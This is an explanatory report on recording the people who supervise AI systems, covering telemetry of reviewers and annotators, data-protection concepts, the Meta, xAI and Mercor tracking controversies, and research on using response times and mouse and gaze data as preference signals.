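# Consent and surveillance in recording the people who supervise AI

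## What is recorded about the people who supervise AI

AI systems depend on people who judge their output. Some label the examples a model learns from, some approve or block what a system is about to do, and some give instructions to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and check the results. In this report, a supervisor is anyone whose judgement shapes or checks an AI system.

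People who supervise AI work on computers, so the companies that engage them can also record what they click, how long they wait, what they change, and in some cases what their screens display or how their faces look. Data that software collects automatically about how a person works is called telemetry. It is useful partly because it can contain oversight signals, meaning information about a supervisor's judgement that could train an AI system or show how well people are checking it. Managers can also use the same data to identify slow workers. People disagree about when such recording is acceptable and who gets to decide.

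### Annotators, reviewers and developers

Annotators produce the labelled data from which models learn. According to *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, most do general work on large datasets, such as marking which figure in a street scene is a pedestrian and which a cyclist, or ranking several chatbot answers from best to worst. The rankings are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards the answers people preferred. A smaller number of annotators are experts, such as doctors who label medical data. Much of the work goes through online platforms to people in countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela, often without a formal employment relationship. Digital Watch's *Human workers behind AI training raise new privacy concerns* reports that contract workers in Nairobi label images and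 video, some of it from inside private homes, under strict confidentiality agreements.

Reviewers supervise a system once it is running. The system proposes an action, such as a payment, a message to a customer or a change to a program, and waits for a reviewer to approve or reject it.

Developers who direct coding agents do some of both jobs. A developer describes a task, the agent writes and tests the code, and the developer corrects the agent, redirects it or accepts its work.

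More and more programmers now work this way, because AI writes most of the new code at several leading companies. At Google, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described that code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in a statement carried by IT Brief UK. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put Claude's share of the company's newly merged code at over 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025, with the engineer "directing and reviewing, rather than typing it themselves". Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus put Claude's share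 of code contributions at more than 90% for September, though the prospectus does not define a contribution. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, described an OpenAI team that forbade itself to write any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, steered the company's Codex agent through roughly 1,500 merged changes in five months.

These figures measure code rather than people, and they come from companies that sell coding agents, but they all show the same trend. Anthropic reports that, outside these companies, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

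People are giving less attention to each change. According to the prospectus, the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and reading speed has not risen to match. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up, and an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they are merged. On Lopopolo's team, human review is optional and agents do almost all the reviewing. Under these conditions, a record that somebody approved a change becomes less informative, and it becomes more tempting to record how they came to approve it.

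### Layers of telemetry

Telemetry about supervisors ranges from data the work requires to data about their bodies. The least intrusive kind is the decision itself, such as a label, ranking, approval or refusal. Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents the fields in detail. The agent can stop and ask for permission before it edits a file or runs a command, and Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the manual for organisations that want to track usage, lists the answer ("accept" or "reject") among the things the software can log. The software also logs where the decision came from, which matters because a settings file can grant permission without anyone looking at the request.

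Some systems also record how long people take. Claude Code can record how many milliseconds it waited for a permission decision, through a tracing feature that Anthropic leaves off by default. Annotation platforms enforce time limits. Privacy International reports that workers in Venezuela and Colombia described strict timers that often left no time for a bathroom break, and that when the time ran out, the platform returned the task to the pool for someone else.

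Edits and scrolling reveal more about how a person thinks. An edit shows where a supervisor disagreed with a system, and scrolling gives some idea of how much of a document appeared on their screen. Researchers call this implicit feedback, meaning a preference or doubt that the person has not stated but that an observer infers from their behaviour. Anthropic already measures something similar among its own staff by tracking how often they correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task. By mid-2026 that rate had been falling for a year.

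Keystroke logs and screenshots go further because they capture whatever else is on the machine, such as a message to a spouse or a medical appointment. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* described Meta's programme for its US employees, which collects keystrokes and occasional screen snapshots. A single setting can determine how much is recorded. Claude Code can count the seconds a user is active at the keyboard and log the length of each instruction, once an organisation has switched on this telemetry and chosen where to send it. The text of the instruction is left out by default, but changing one variable includes it, and an administrator can configure telemetry for every user at once.

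Cameras, microphones and eye trackers record the person directly and the work only indirectly. Privacy International mentions employers that use facial recognition software to monitor a worker's expression or mood. Gaze data is attractive for oversight because an eye tracker might show whether a reviewer looked at the dangerous line. But while supervisors can keep their private email from being recorded by not opening it during working hours, they can't do the same with their faces.

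Inferred states such as fatigue, boredom or doubt lie at the far end. Software calculates them from the other layers because no sensor detects them directly, and it can use just the less intrusive ones. For example, pauses that lengthen towards the end of a shift may be enough for a guess at tiredness. The ordering is therefore only a rough guide to how much a record reveals. A year of decision times under a worker's name may reveal more than one screenshot. It is also hard to know how a worker would dispute a fatigue score, whereas they can argue about what a screenshot shows.

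### A two-second approval

Consider a reviewer who works on contract for a software company. A coding agent proposes a change to the company's program. The reviewer approves it after 2 seconds, having scrolled through a tenth of it. A log entry for that moment could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 12 November 2026, 14:03:27 | When the reviewer decided |
| user.email | reviewer@example.com | Who decided |
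| tool_name | Edit | The agent asked to change a file |
| decision | accept | The reviewer let the change through |
| source | user_temporary | A person, and not a settings file, gave the approval |
| duration_ms | 2000 | The agent waited 2 seconds for the answer |
| scroll_depth | 10% | The reviewer scrolled through a tenth of the change |

The case and its scroll field are hypothetical. The other fields follow those Anthropic documents for Claude Code, which includes the user's e-mail address in every record if the address is available. Claude Code spreads these fields over more than one record, but an administrator can join the records using the identifier attached to each request by the agent.

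Even so, the entry doesn't show whether the review was careless. The reviewer may have approved the change without reading it, may have already read it in another window, or may have known that the remaining nine-tenths was a machine-made list that nobody checks by eye. Quick review is not always careless. Lopopolo reports that people can review most of the team's routine clean-up changes in under a minute each. Two seconds is much less than a minute, but how much reading a change needs depends on the change, and the log doesn't record how much this one needed.

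### Four purposes for one entry

A company that wants to train a model would use the reviewer's decision as a label, an example of a change that a human found acceptable. It could also use how long the reviewer waited and how far they scrolled as implicit feedback about the label, for instance by giving a hasty approval less weight. The reviewer's name would add little for this purpose.

Companies already use supervisors' work in similar ways. Lopopolo's team turns review comments into documentation and automatic rules for its agents. Anthropic picked out 129 moments in real Claude Code sessions when one of its researchers took a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for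 the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments where the human had room to do better, so the comparison favoured the models. The test still shows that records of people directing an AI can also be used to measure the model's own judgement.

To check whether a reviewer handled a change properly, a company needs to know who the reviewer was, what they decided and whether the change was sound. The entry doesn't record whether the change was sound. The company might learn that from a second reviewer, or from a fault that surfaces weeks later. If the change was sound, the approval was correct, however little the reviewer read before giving it.

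An auditor who wants to show that human oversight works is less interested in individuals. The auditor would want thousands of such entries, to compare the share of approvals made within a few seconds with how much damage each change could have done. Names could be removed or replaced with codes. If a whole team approves risky changes in 2 seconds, its members probably aren't reviewing them, and it hardly matters who approved which change.

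The reviewer's name matters most when records are used to manage and discipline staff. A manager could use the entry when deciding the reviewer's pay, ranking or contract renewal. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code dashboard for business customers displays lines of code accepted and suggestion acceptance rates, ranks top contributors on a leaderboard and exports contribution data for custom reports. VentureBeat's *Anthropic adds usage tracking to Claude Code as enterprise AI spending surges* adds that managers can see each user's average daily spending and average daily lines accepted. Adam Wolff, who manages the Claude Code team, told the outlet that with a big engineering team "you want to know what everyone's doing". Monitoring has had more serious consequences in other kinds of work. Platformer reports that automated systems closely monitored Facebook's content moderators, who could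 lose their jobs over a few errors in a week.

The reviewer in the example does well on measures like accepted lines, because each quick approval adds to the total and raises the acceptance rate. An auditor could read the same entry as a sign that oversight has failed. A reviewer who knows about only one of these uses of the record will have trouble deciding how to behave.

### Legal terms and the four positions

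The log entry does not determine what it will be used for. Much of data protection law deals with this problem, and readers need a few of its terms to follow the dispute.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The log entry is personal data because it includes the reviewer's e-mail address. It would still be personal data if the company replaced the address with a number that it could match to the reviewer.

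An organisation needs a legal basis to handle personal data. The GDPR allows six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of somebody's life, a public task, and legitimate interest. An organisation relying on legitimate interest does not need consent, but it must have a real aim, need the data for that aim, and weigh the aim against the person's rights. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must be able to withdraw it later. One of the main disputes is whether a box a reviewer ticked on the first day of a contract meets these conditions.

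Under the rule of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Suppose the company told the reviewer that it logs waiting times to audit the approval step. If it later uses those times in deciding whether to renew the contract, it has a purpose limitation problem. Such reuse is called function creep because it often happens gradually.

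A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful or useful conduct because they know or suspect that someone is watching. For example, a reviewer might stop asking a colleague about a doubtful line because the question would show up in the log as a long pause.

There are four main views on when companies may record the people who supervise AI. Some people think companies may record clicks, pauses and edits as training data, because these reflect human judgement that AI systems need and cannot easily learn elsewhere. People concerned mainly with oversight argue that an approval proves little without a record that somebody actually checked. Critics of workplace surveillance reply that workers who depend on a company for their income cannot freely consent to being recorded by it, whatever they sign. Others accept recording if workers or their representatives have negotiated protections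 covering what the company collects, who sees it and which decisions it may influence.

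## Recording at Meta, xAI and Mercor

Meta, xAI and Mercor have each recorded people whose work trains AI systems, and each faced protests or lawsuits over it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wanted examples of ordinary computer use for its AI agents. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wanted to track the tutors who train its chatbot, Grok. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert contractors, took screenshots while the contractors worked. Meta's case is by far the best documented, because employees leaked memos throughout and some later sued the company.

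### What Meta collected

On 21 April 2026 a research scientist at Meta told colleagues about a tool called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), it would run on the computers of US staff, record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of their screens. The stated purpose was to improve Meta's models at tasks they did poorly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

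Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had described a larger ambition in a memo the day before. He wanted agents to do most of the work while employees directed and reviewed them. He also wanted the agents to notice where a person had felt the need to intervene, and to use that oversight signal to do better next time. Bosworth did not say how Meta would train the agents, but Andy Stone, a company spokesman, confirmed that MCI data would be among the inputs. Employees who had heard only about dropdown menus might not have expected their data to be used this way.

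Stone also said that Meta would not use the data for performance assessments or anything besides training models, and that safeguards protected "sensitive content". He did not say which kinds of content the tool would leave out.

By May, the tool was known to collect data from more than 200 apps and websites, according to *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*, a Reuters report carried by the Daily Herald. Internal materials described in The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* listed browsing history, clipboard actions and code changes among the things the tool might capture. The tool also captured emails and direct messages that US staff received, wherever the sender was. Meta said that it had installed MCI only on US machines, that it cared about how people used computers and not about what was on their screens, and that it had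 notified employees abroad. But an employee abroad who objected could do little except stop writing to US colleagues.

Meta told staff that it would "dissociate" the data from information identifying the employee, and that as a result nobody could look up or delete one person's records. This makes it harder for a manager to search for somebody by name, but it also means that an employee who typed a password while the tool was running could not ask Meta to remove it. Removing the name from a file also does little to hide who wrote a signed email.

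### No way out on a work laptop

Employees immediately asked whether they could refuse. Bosworth replied that there was no opt-out on a company laptop, as Platformer reported from screenshots of the discussion. When someone pointed out that the tool could observe staff on Gmail, he suggested that worried employees avoid checking personal email at work. Someone else asked what kind of privacy review the project had gone through, and Bosworth answered, "the usual kind?"

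His advice about email assumes that people can keep private business off a work computer, but many of Meta's employees had not done so. One wrote in an internal comment that they had opened tax and medical information on their work computer, "as have many thousands of employees". Others worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

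The timing made things worse because Meta was about to lay off a tenth of its workforce, starting on 20 May, and some employees feared that the data would help build their replacements. Employees also complained that the software drained their laptop batteries, and some who worked from home found that it used up a month's internet allowance within days.

Some staff resisted by ignoring the tool's permission pop-ups or disabling the software, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta scales back its employee tracking tool after staff backlash* (2026), a newsletter item relaying The Information's reporting. Others signed a petition asking the company to stop. It had over 1,500 signatures by early June and eventually more than 1,800.

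Meta made some concessions in June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its Superintelligence Labs unit, told employees that they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request a full exemption. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that exemptions were open to remote workers with bandwidth or charging problems and to employees handling sensitive material. Employees who simply objected to the recording did not clearly qualify. Meta also said that it would store summaries of activity instead of exact keystrokes and let only a handful of engineers see the raw data.

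The petition's organisers still demanded that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended it to staff, saying that models learn well from watching skilled people at work.

Bosworth later gave a different account of the concession. In an interview filmed in late June and summarised in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he said that Meta had widened the opt-outs because it was collecting too much similar data, and a model learns more from variety than from volume. He described the result as an "infinite pause" for anyone who wanted it. That description is generous, because each press of the button paused recording for only 30 minutes. Even if the software allowed consecutive pauses, staying unrecorded for an eight-hour day would have meant pressing it 16 times.

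If the data was as repetitive as he says, Meta gained little by making everyone take part and might have obtained much of what it needed from volunteers. This would not hold if the people who refused were also the ones doing the most unusual work, and staff with sensitive jobs may well do both.

### The exposure in June

Meta paused the programme because it had failed to secure the data. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, collected the first reports. A Meta engineer said that anyone inside the company could open databases filled with MCI data. Kasriel said that Meta had discovered the problem on 18 June and dealt with it within four hours, but the first fix did not hold and the company had to restrict access again. Meta announced the pause on 22 June, but Quartz reported that the tool was still collecting data from some users that afternoon.

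Meta's internal notice listed full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and "people & performance data" among the affected records. Ynetnews' *Meta’s AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers’ sensitive data* describes a permissions failure in database systems containing about 45,000 tables. That figure indicates the size of the systems, not how many tables held MCI data. Ynetnews also counts medical and financial information among the exposed material. Ticong is more careful, noting that employees had warned the tool could collect such details but nobody had confirmed that they were in the open tables.

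Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. One employee quoted by Quartz agreed that there was no sign of malicious access but was "incensed" that Meta had not locked the data down as it had promised.

Bosworth said that only a handful of people could reach the original data, but a researcher working with a transformed version had put it somewhere it should not have gone. He insisted that there had been no breach, apparently meaning that no outsider got in. If his account is right, the limits on raw data that Meta announced at the start of June may have worked as designed and still failed to protect the people recorded. Training a model involves copying data, filtering it and converting it into other forms, and every version needs the same protection as the original.

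Kasriel said that Meta would restart MCI only once it was confident in its data protection controls. In mid-September, Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it resumed. Bosworth had refused employees that choice in April.

### Did Meta train a model on the data?

Accounts of how Meta used the recordings conflict. Quartz wrote in June that they went into Meta's training pipeline, and The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) also described the tool as feeding everything it captured into Meta's models. Three months later, Business Standard reported that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it.

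The June articles may only have described what the programme was for. Bosworth's interview offers slightly better evidence, since a researcher had been working "downstream" with the data and Meta had looked at enough of it to find it repetitive. So the company was processing the recordings. It is still unknown whether any model learned from them. This matters to the people recorded because removing what a trained model has learned from data is much harder than deleting the data itself.

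### The layoffs lawsuit

On 13 July, 26 Meta employees sued the company in a federal court in California. All had received layoff notices and had taken protected leave for illness, pregnancy or family care. They alleged that Meta had used AI systems to help choose whom to dismiss. According to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), the inputs they named included keystroke and activity-monitoring data, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI tools.

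The alleged unfairness arises because an employee who is away for twelve weeks types less, writes less code and uses fewer AI tools than a colleague who was there throughout. A score that adds up activity without allowing for the absence will rank that employee lower, even if the software has no record of the leave. One plaintiff says her score for adopting AI fell for this reason, according to Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* (2026), a law firm's note on the case.

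The plaintiffs also tie their claim to the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports their allegation that Meta deployed a monitoring programme across its workforce and only later announced it internally as MCI. They say it captured messages, email and browser history and, in some cases, voice, video and location. Meta announced MCI on 21 April and planned to begin the layoffs on 20 May. If recording began with the announcement, the programme had only about a month in which it could have contributed to the layoffs. The allegation is considerably stronger if recording began earlier, as the plaintiffs say it did.

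Meta denies all of this. It says that people, not AI, made the decisions, and that it did not base its choice of whom to lay off on AI usage. In April, Stone had said that MCI data would be used only for training. If the plaintiffs are right, that assurance was false, but they have not proved it and have had great difficulty obtaining evidence.

Wiessner reports in *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* that Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to temporarily block Meta's dismissals, observing that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". He said he had to take the company at its word because they could not produce evidence to rebut its account. He left open the possibility of a longer-lasting order if they found evidence that Meta had used AI improperly. But the plaintiffs' lawyers said that Meta held virtually all the relevant information,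 and they resorted to asking current and former employees to come forward.

Like most American workers, the plaintiffs had also signed agreements to settle disputes through arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. They could ask the court only for a temporary order, and they wanted one that would keep them in their jobs during an independent audit of the selection process. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reported that Orrick told them at a hearing on 24 August that they were unlikely to get it. He was not persuaded from the record that they would probably win, and he thought their claims were better suited to arbitration. Arbitration is confidential, so even if an arbitrator finds out how Meta used the activity data, the other people Meta recorded may never learn what the arbitrator found.

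None of this proves the allegation. Orrick's reasons concerned missing evidence, and he also said the case raised serious questions. But the case does show how little an employee can do to check a company's promise about how it will use recordings. Holland & Hart also warn employers who rely on a human to make the final decision that this review adds little if a manager merely approves a ranking built on flawed inputs. The reviewer who approved a code change in two seconds would pose the same problem.

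### xAI's tutors and their own laptops

xAI had met a similar protest in July 2025, nine months before Meta's announcement. The company told the tutors who train Grok to install Hubstaff, a program that tracks working time and can log the apps and websites a person uses and take screenshots. Business Insider reported that some of the tutors had no company computer and were to install it on their personal laptops.

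xAI's stated reasons concerned management. It wanted to streamline the work, see more clearly what tutors did each day, and direct their time to the company's priorities for human data. The company presented Hubstaff as a way to keep track of tutors' work and not as a new source of training data.

Tutors objected that this was surveillance presented as a productivity measure, and that the software ran on computers they also used for personal things. Bosworth could at least tell Meta's staff to keep personal email off their work computers. A tutor whose only computer is their own can't follow that advice, and has to trust the software to stop recording when the shift ends.

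xAI then retreated part of the way. Tutors who had asked for a company laptop could wait until it arrived before installing Hubstaff. This dealt with the strongest objection, about private machines, and left the tracking itself in place.

### Mercor's screenshots

Mercor's contractors include doctors, lawyers and other professionals who write and grade material for AI developers. The company tracked their work with Insightful, a monitoring program that took screenshots of their computers.

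A screenshot can help someone paid by the hour prove that they worked. If that person also practices as a doctor or lawyer, the screenshot might show a patient's record or a client's contract. The patient or client has no say in whether the contractor agrees to the screenshot.

On 31 March 2026 Mercor disclosed a data breach. Contractors brought class actions, and Mercor denies their allegations. A breach poses a different danger from the one at Meta, where the people who could open the files were colleagues bound by their employer's rules. A company cannot discipline outsiders who take its data or cut off their access to it.

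| | Meta | xAI | Mercor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Internal announcement in April 2026; wider scope emerged in May | Instruction to install Hubstaff, July 2025 | Contractors worked with Insightful running |
| **Choice** | None on work laptops at first; 30-minute pauses and exemption requests from June | Required; some tutors could wait for a company laptop | Tracking formed part of the paid work |
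| **Purpose** | Training AI models; plaintiffs allege use in layoffs, which Meta denies | Managing tutors' time and tasks | Tracking contractors' work |
| **Security** | Staff across the company could open the data | Software ran on some personal laptops | Breach disclosed on 31 March 2026 |
| **Outcome** | Suspended on 22 June; optional if revived | Tracking continued after a partial concession | Class actions; Mercor denies the allegations |

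## The case for recording behaviour as training data

Of the three companies, only Meta said it wanted its recordings as training data. Its argument starts from a shortage of such data. Language models learned to write from text that people had already published, but nobody had published a comparable record of how people book a meeting room or track down a bug. In 2024, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work but then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, called a lack of data the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities he wanted models to have. According to Platformer, he also said that no pool of valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere". A finished spreadsheet shows only the result of someone's work. An agent that has to produce one also needs examples of which menu to open and how to recover from a wrong click, and a recording of someone at work provides them.

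Meta could have hired people to make such recordings. At a company meeting, in audio that later leaked, Mark Zuckerberg explained why he preferred to use his own staff. According to *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, he said that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* adds that the recording covered VSCode, the program in which most of the engineers write code. A model that imitates people picks up their habits, so it would learn better habits from an engineer who reads the error message before changing anything than from one who tries things until the error goes away.

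Almost anyone with an office job can show Meta's models how to use a dropdown menu, but expertise matters much more for Andrew Bosworth's larger ambition of having agents learn from the moments when a person felt the need to step in. Even there, people are useful examples only where their judgement is still better than the model's. Anthropic's comparison of models with its own researchers suggests that this advantage is shrinking. If models keep improving relative to the people who direct them, recordings of routine decisions will be worth less, and companies will mostly want recordings of the rarer moments when the person was right and the agent was wrong.

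### Who owns a record of work

Defenders of recording can also argue from ownership. The company bought the laptop, pays for the employee's time and usually owns the code and documents the employee produces. It can already read a file's revision history without asking anyone. On this view, a record of how the employee wrote the file is a by-product of work the company has paid for. Platformer compares Meta's programme to factory management a century ago, when managers stood over workers with stopwatches and broke skilled labour into measurable motions. The comparison was a criticism, but a defender could accept it and reply that a firm is entitled to study its own production methods.

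A company that owns a laptop has a good claim to decide what software runs on it, but a much weaker claim to everything that appears on its screen. Meta's tool captured messages from people who had never touched a Meta laptop in the United States, and a colleague's message about an illness does not become company property just because it arrived on company equipment. The ownership argument does not apply at all to the xAI tutors who had to install tracking software on their own computers.

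A company's claim to recordings as a by-product of paid work can also be disputed. An engineer's salary pays for working software, and a recording that helps to train a commercial model is a second product, for which staff might reasonably expect extra pay. Ownership is therefore a fairly good argument for using finished work and its revision history. To justify recording pauses and mouse movements, the company needs to show that they contain something valuable that the finished work lacks.

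### What a pause adds to a choice

Pauses might show how strongly a supervisor preferred one result to another. When a supervisor compares two chatbot answers, the only record is normally which one they picked. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li et al., 2024) shows how the time taken to choose can provide more information, using the EZ diffusion model, a simple model of decision-making from psychology.

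In this model, a person first spends some time taking in the two options. Evidence then builds up in their mind. It drifts towards the option they prefer, but random noise pushes it back and forth on the way. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold on one side or the other. The strength of the preference, v, sets how fast the evidence drifts. The threshold, a, sets how much evidence the person wants before deciding, so a cautious person has a higher a. If the noise has a standard size of one, the probability that the person chooses the option they prefer is

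1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

and the mean decision time, leaving out the initial reading, is

(a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off just below 1.

The second formula follows from the first. Score each choice of the preferred option as +1 and each choice of the other as −1, and the average score comes to tanh(av). At the moment of decision the evidence stands at either +a or −a, so on average it stands at a × tanh(av). Evidence also drifts at a rate of v per unit of time, so the same average must equal v times the mean decision time. Dividing by v gives the formula for the time, and rearranging gives the result that makes timing useful:

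v / a = average choice / average decision time

People who choose consistently and quickly have strong preferences, and the ratio measures how strong. With the threshold set at 1, and time in arbitrary units, the numbers look like this:

| Preference strength (v) | Chooses the preferred option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

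Strengths of 2 and 3 are very hard to tell apart from choices alone, because an observer would have to count rare slips, which occur in about 18 of every thousand decisions at strength 2 and 2 or 3 of every thousand at strength 3. The mean decision time, however, is nearly a third shorter at strength 3. Individual times vary widely, so a single pause reveals very little. Under the model's assumptions, about 25 decisions at each strength are enough for the gap in mean times to reach twice its standard error, a common test of whether a difference is more than chance. With choices alone, it would take more than 300.

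Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost everything it recommends. The skips look identical, but a customer who skips one product instantly and hesitates over another probably dislikes the first more. To test their method, they took three datasets of real people's choices and response times, fitted their model to each participant, and simulated a system that had to find the person's favourite option using a limited amount of that person's time. The system made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. Response times helped when preferences were strong. When a person liked two options about equally, their inconsistent choices already showed this, and timing added little.

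That version assumed that a person's liking for an option is a weighted sum of its features, and that the system chooses its own questions. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the method to neural networks and to comparisons that a developer has already collected, which is closer to how companies train chatbots. They prove that, in the weighted-sum case, the system's error grows exponentially as preferences get stronger if it learns from choices alone, but only polynomially if it also uses response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) covers models that adapt to a new person from examples in the prompt, without further training. It proves that such adaptation cannot work for every kind of person using yes-or-no choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limit.

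Both results depend on people deciding roughly as the diffusion model describes. Sawarni and colleagues ran their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image-comparison task. Their method clearly beat the choice-only method there, but the experiments can't show how well the model describes an annotator at the end of a long shift.

### Experiments with mice and eyes

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test on real behaviour, reported in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to ask chatbots about topics the workers knew only slightly. With the workers' consent, a website recorded the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where each person was looking, about ten times a second. The dataset covers 59 people and 1,336 questions.

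In 695 of those questions, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. The researchers then trained reward models, programs that predict which answer a person will prefer and that developers use to steer a chatbot's training. Reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The best model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Some of that gain may come from the type of model, because the text-only models were language models and the best one was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. When the researchers gave the behavioural data to one of the language models, it reached only 59%.

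They then used the predictions to train eight small language models, and had another AI system score the results from 1 to 10. Training on the text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions based on mouse data raised it by 0.35. In a small check on 30 prompts with one of the models, human raters also preferred the results from behavioural data to those from text alone.

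The 0.35 gain came from a version without the webcam. Adding gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, so a company that wanted the benefits found in this experiment would have had no reason to film anyone's eyes. The gaze data did make the reward model slightly more accurate, but the researchers suspect that the system was fitting noise in the gaze estimates.

The mouse data was informative largely because people have to scroll to read a long answer, and they tend to finish answers they like. More time spent on an answer therefore suggested that the worker liked it. In the diffusion model, more time before a decision suggests a weak preference. These findings are compatible because the first concerns time spent on a single answer and the second concerns time spent choosing between two. But a reviewer may well spend ten minutes on one part of a code change because something looks wrong, and a model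 trained on the habits of chatbot users would predict approval. The random forest could learn to predict preferences from the mouse data only because the workers had also stated which answers they preferred. Anyone who applied the method to code review would need to collect reviewers' stated judgements too.

An earlier experiment, *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), improved reward models without recording its annotators. It used software, already trained on public eye-tracking datasets, that predicts how long a typical reader's eyes will rest on each word. Adding these predictions to reward models for two existing collections of human preferences raised accuracy from about 66% to between 70% and 71% on one (416 test comparisons) and from about 54% to as much as 62% on the other (364). The software computed its predictions from the text alone, so the gain can't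 have come from any annotator's private doubts. At least some of the benefit of gaze data seems to come from general knowledge about how people read, which researchers can gather from a few laboratory volunteers instead of recording every annotator.

### Accepted and rejected code

Chatbot developers want implicit feedback partly because users rarely give explicit feedback. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people seldom click on links in an answer either. Coding tools get more feedback. A tool that suggests the next few lines of a program gets feedback on every suggestion, because the programmer either accepts the lines or keeps typing. An agent such as Claude Code gets feedback whenever it asks a person for permission to edit a file.

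A simple way to learn from these verdicts is to turn them into a score. Suppose a company gives its model 2 points for each suggestion a developer accepts and deducts 1 point for each one the developer ignores. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is more than one-third. A model trained to raise its score would learn to write better suggestions and to hold back those below that threshold.

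Acceptance is a crude measure of whether a suggestion was useful, though. A developer may accept ten lines just to have something to work from, and then rewrite eight of them. A company that logs only the acceptance will count this as a success, while one that also logs the edits can see that most of the suggestion was no use. This gives companies a reason to collect more revealing data. Chang and colleagues point to earlier research that improved language models using people's edits, conversational replies, clicks and copying. A company would also have to leave out approvals that no person gave, such as those that Claude Code takes from a settings file.

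Companies seem willing to pay for businesses that have this kind of data. Platformer reported in April 2026 that SpaceX, which had bought xAI, had secured the right to acquire the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. The analyst Ben Thompson said Cursor would bring data as well as its product and reach.

How much say developers have over being recorded depends partly on who runs the account. An administrator can turn on Claude Code's telemetry for a whole organisation, so someone who uses it at work may not be able to turn it off themselves. They could stop using the tool to avoid being recorded, but that is hardly realistic in a team that writes most of its code with agents.

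### Doubt, care or a phone call

The diffusion model treats a slow decision as a close one. In practice a slow reviewer may just be careful. Suppose three reviewers all have a preference strength of 1, and differ only in how much evidence they want before they decide:

| Reviewer | Threshold (a) | Chooses the preferred option | Mean decision time | Apparent strength (v / a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
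| Typical | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1 |
| Careful | 2 | 98.2% | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Hasty | 0.2 | 59.9% | 0.04 | 5 |

The careful reviewer's preference appears half as strong as is typical, and the hasty reviewer's appears five times as strong, even though the hasty reviewer picks the wrong option four times in ten. A company that pooled their data without adjusting for this would give the most weight to the reviewer who paid the least attention, and would mistake a two-second approval of a code change for extreme confidence.

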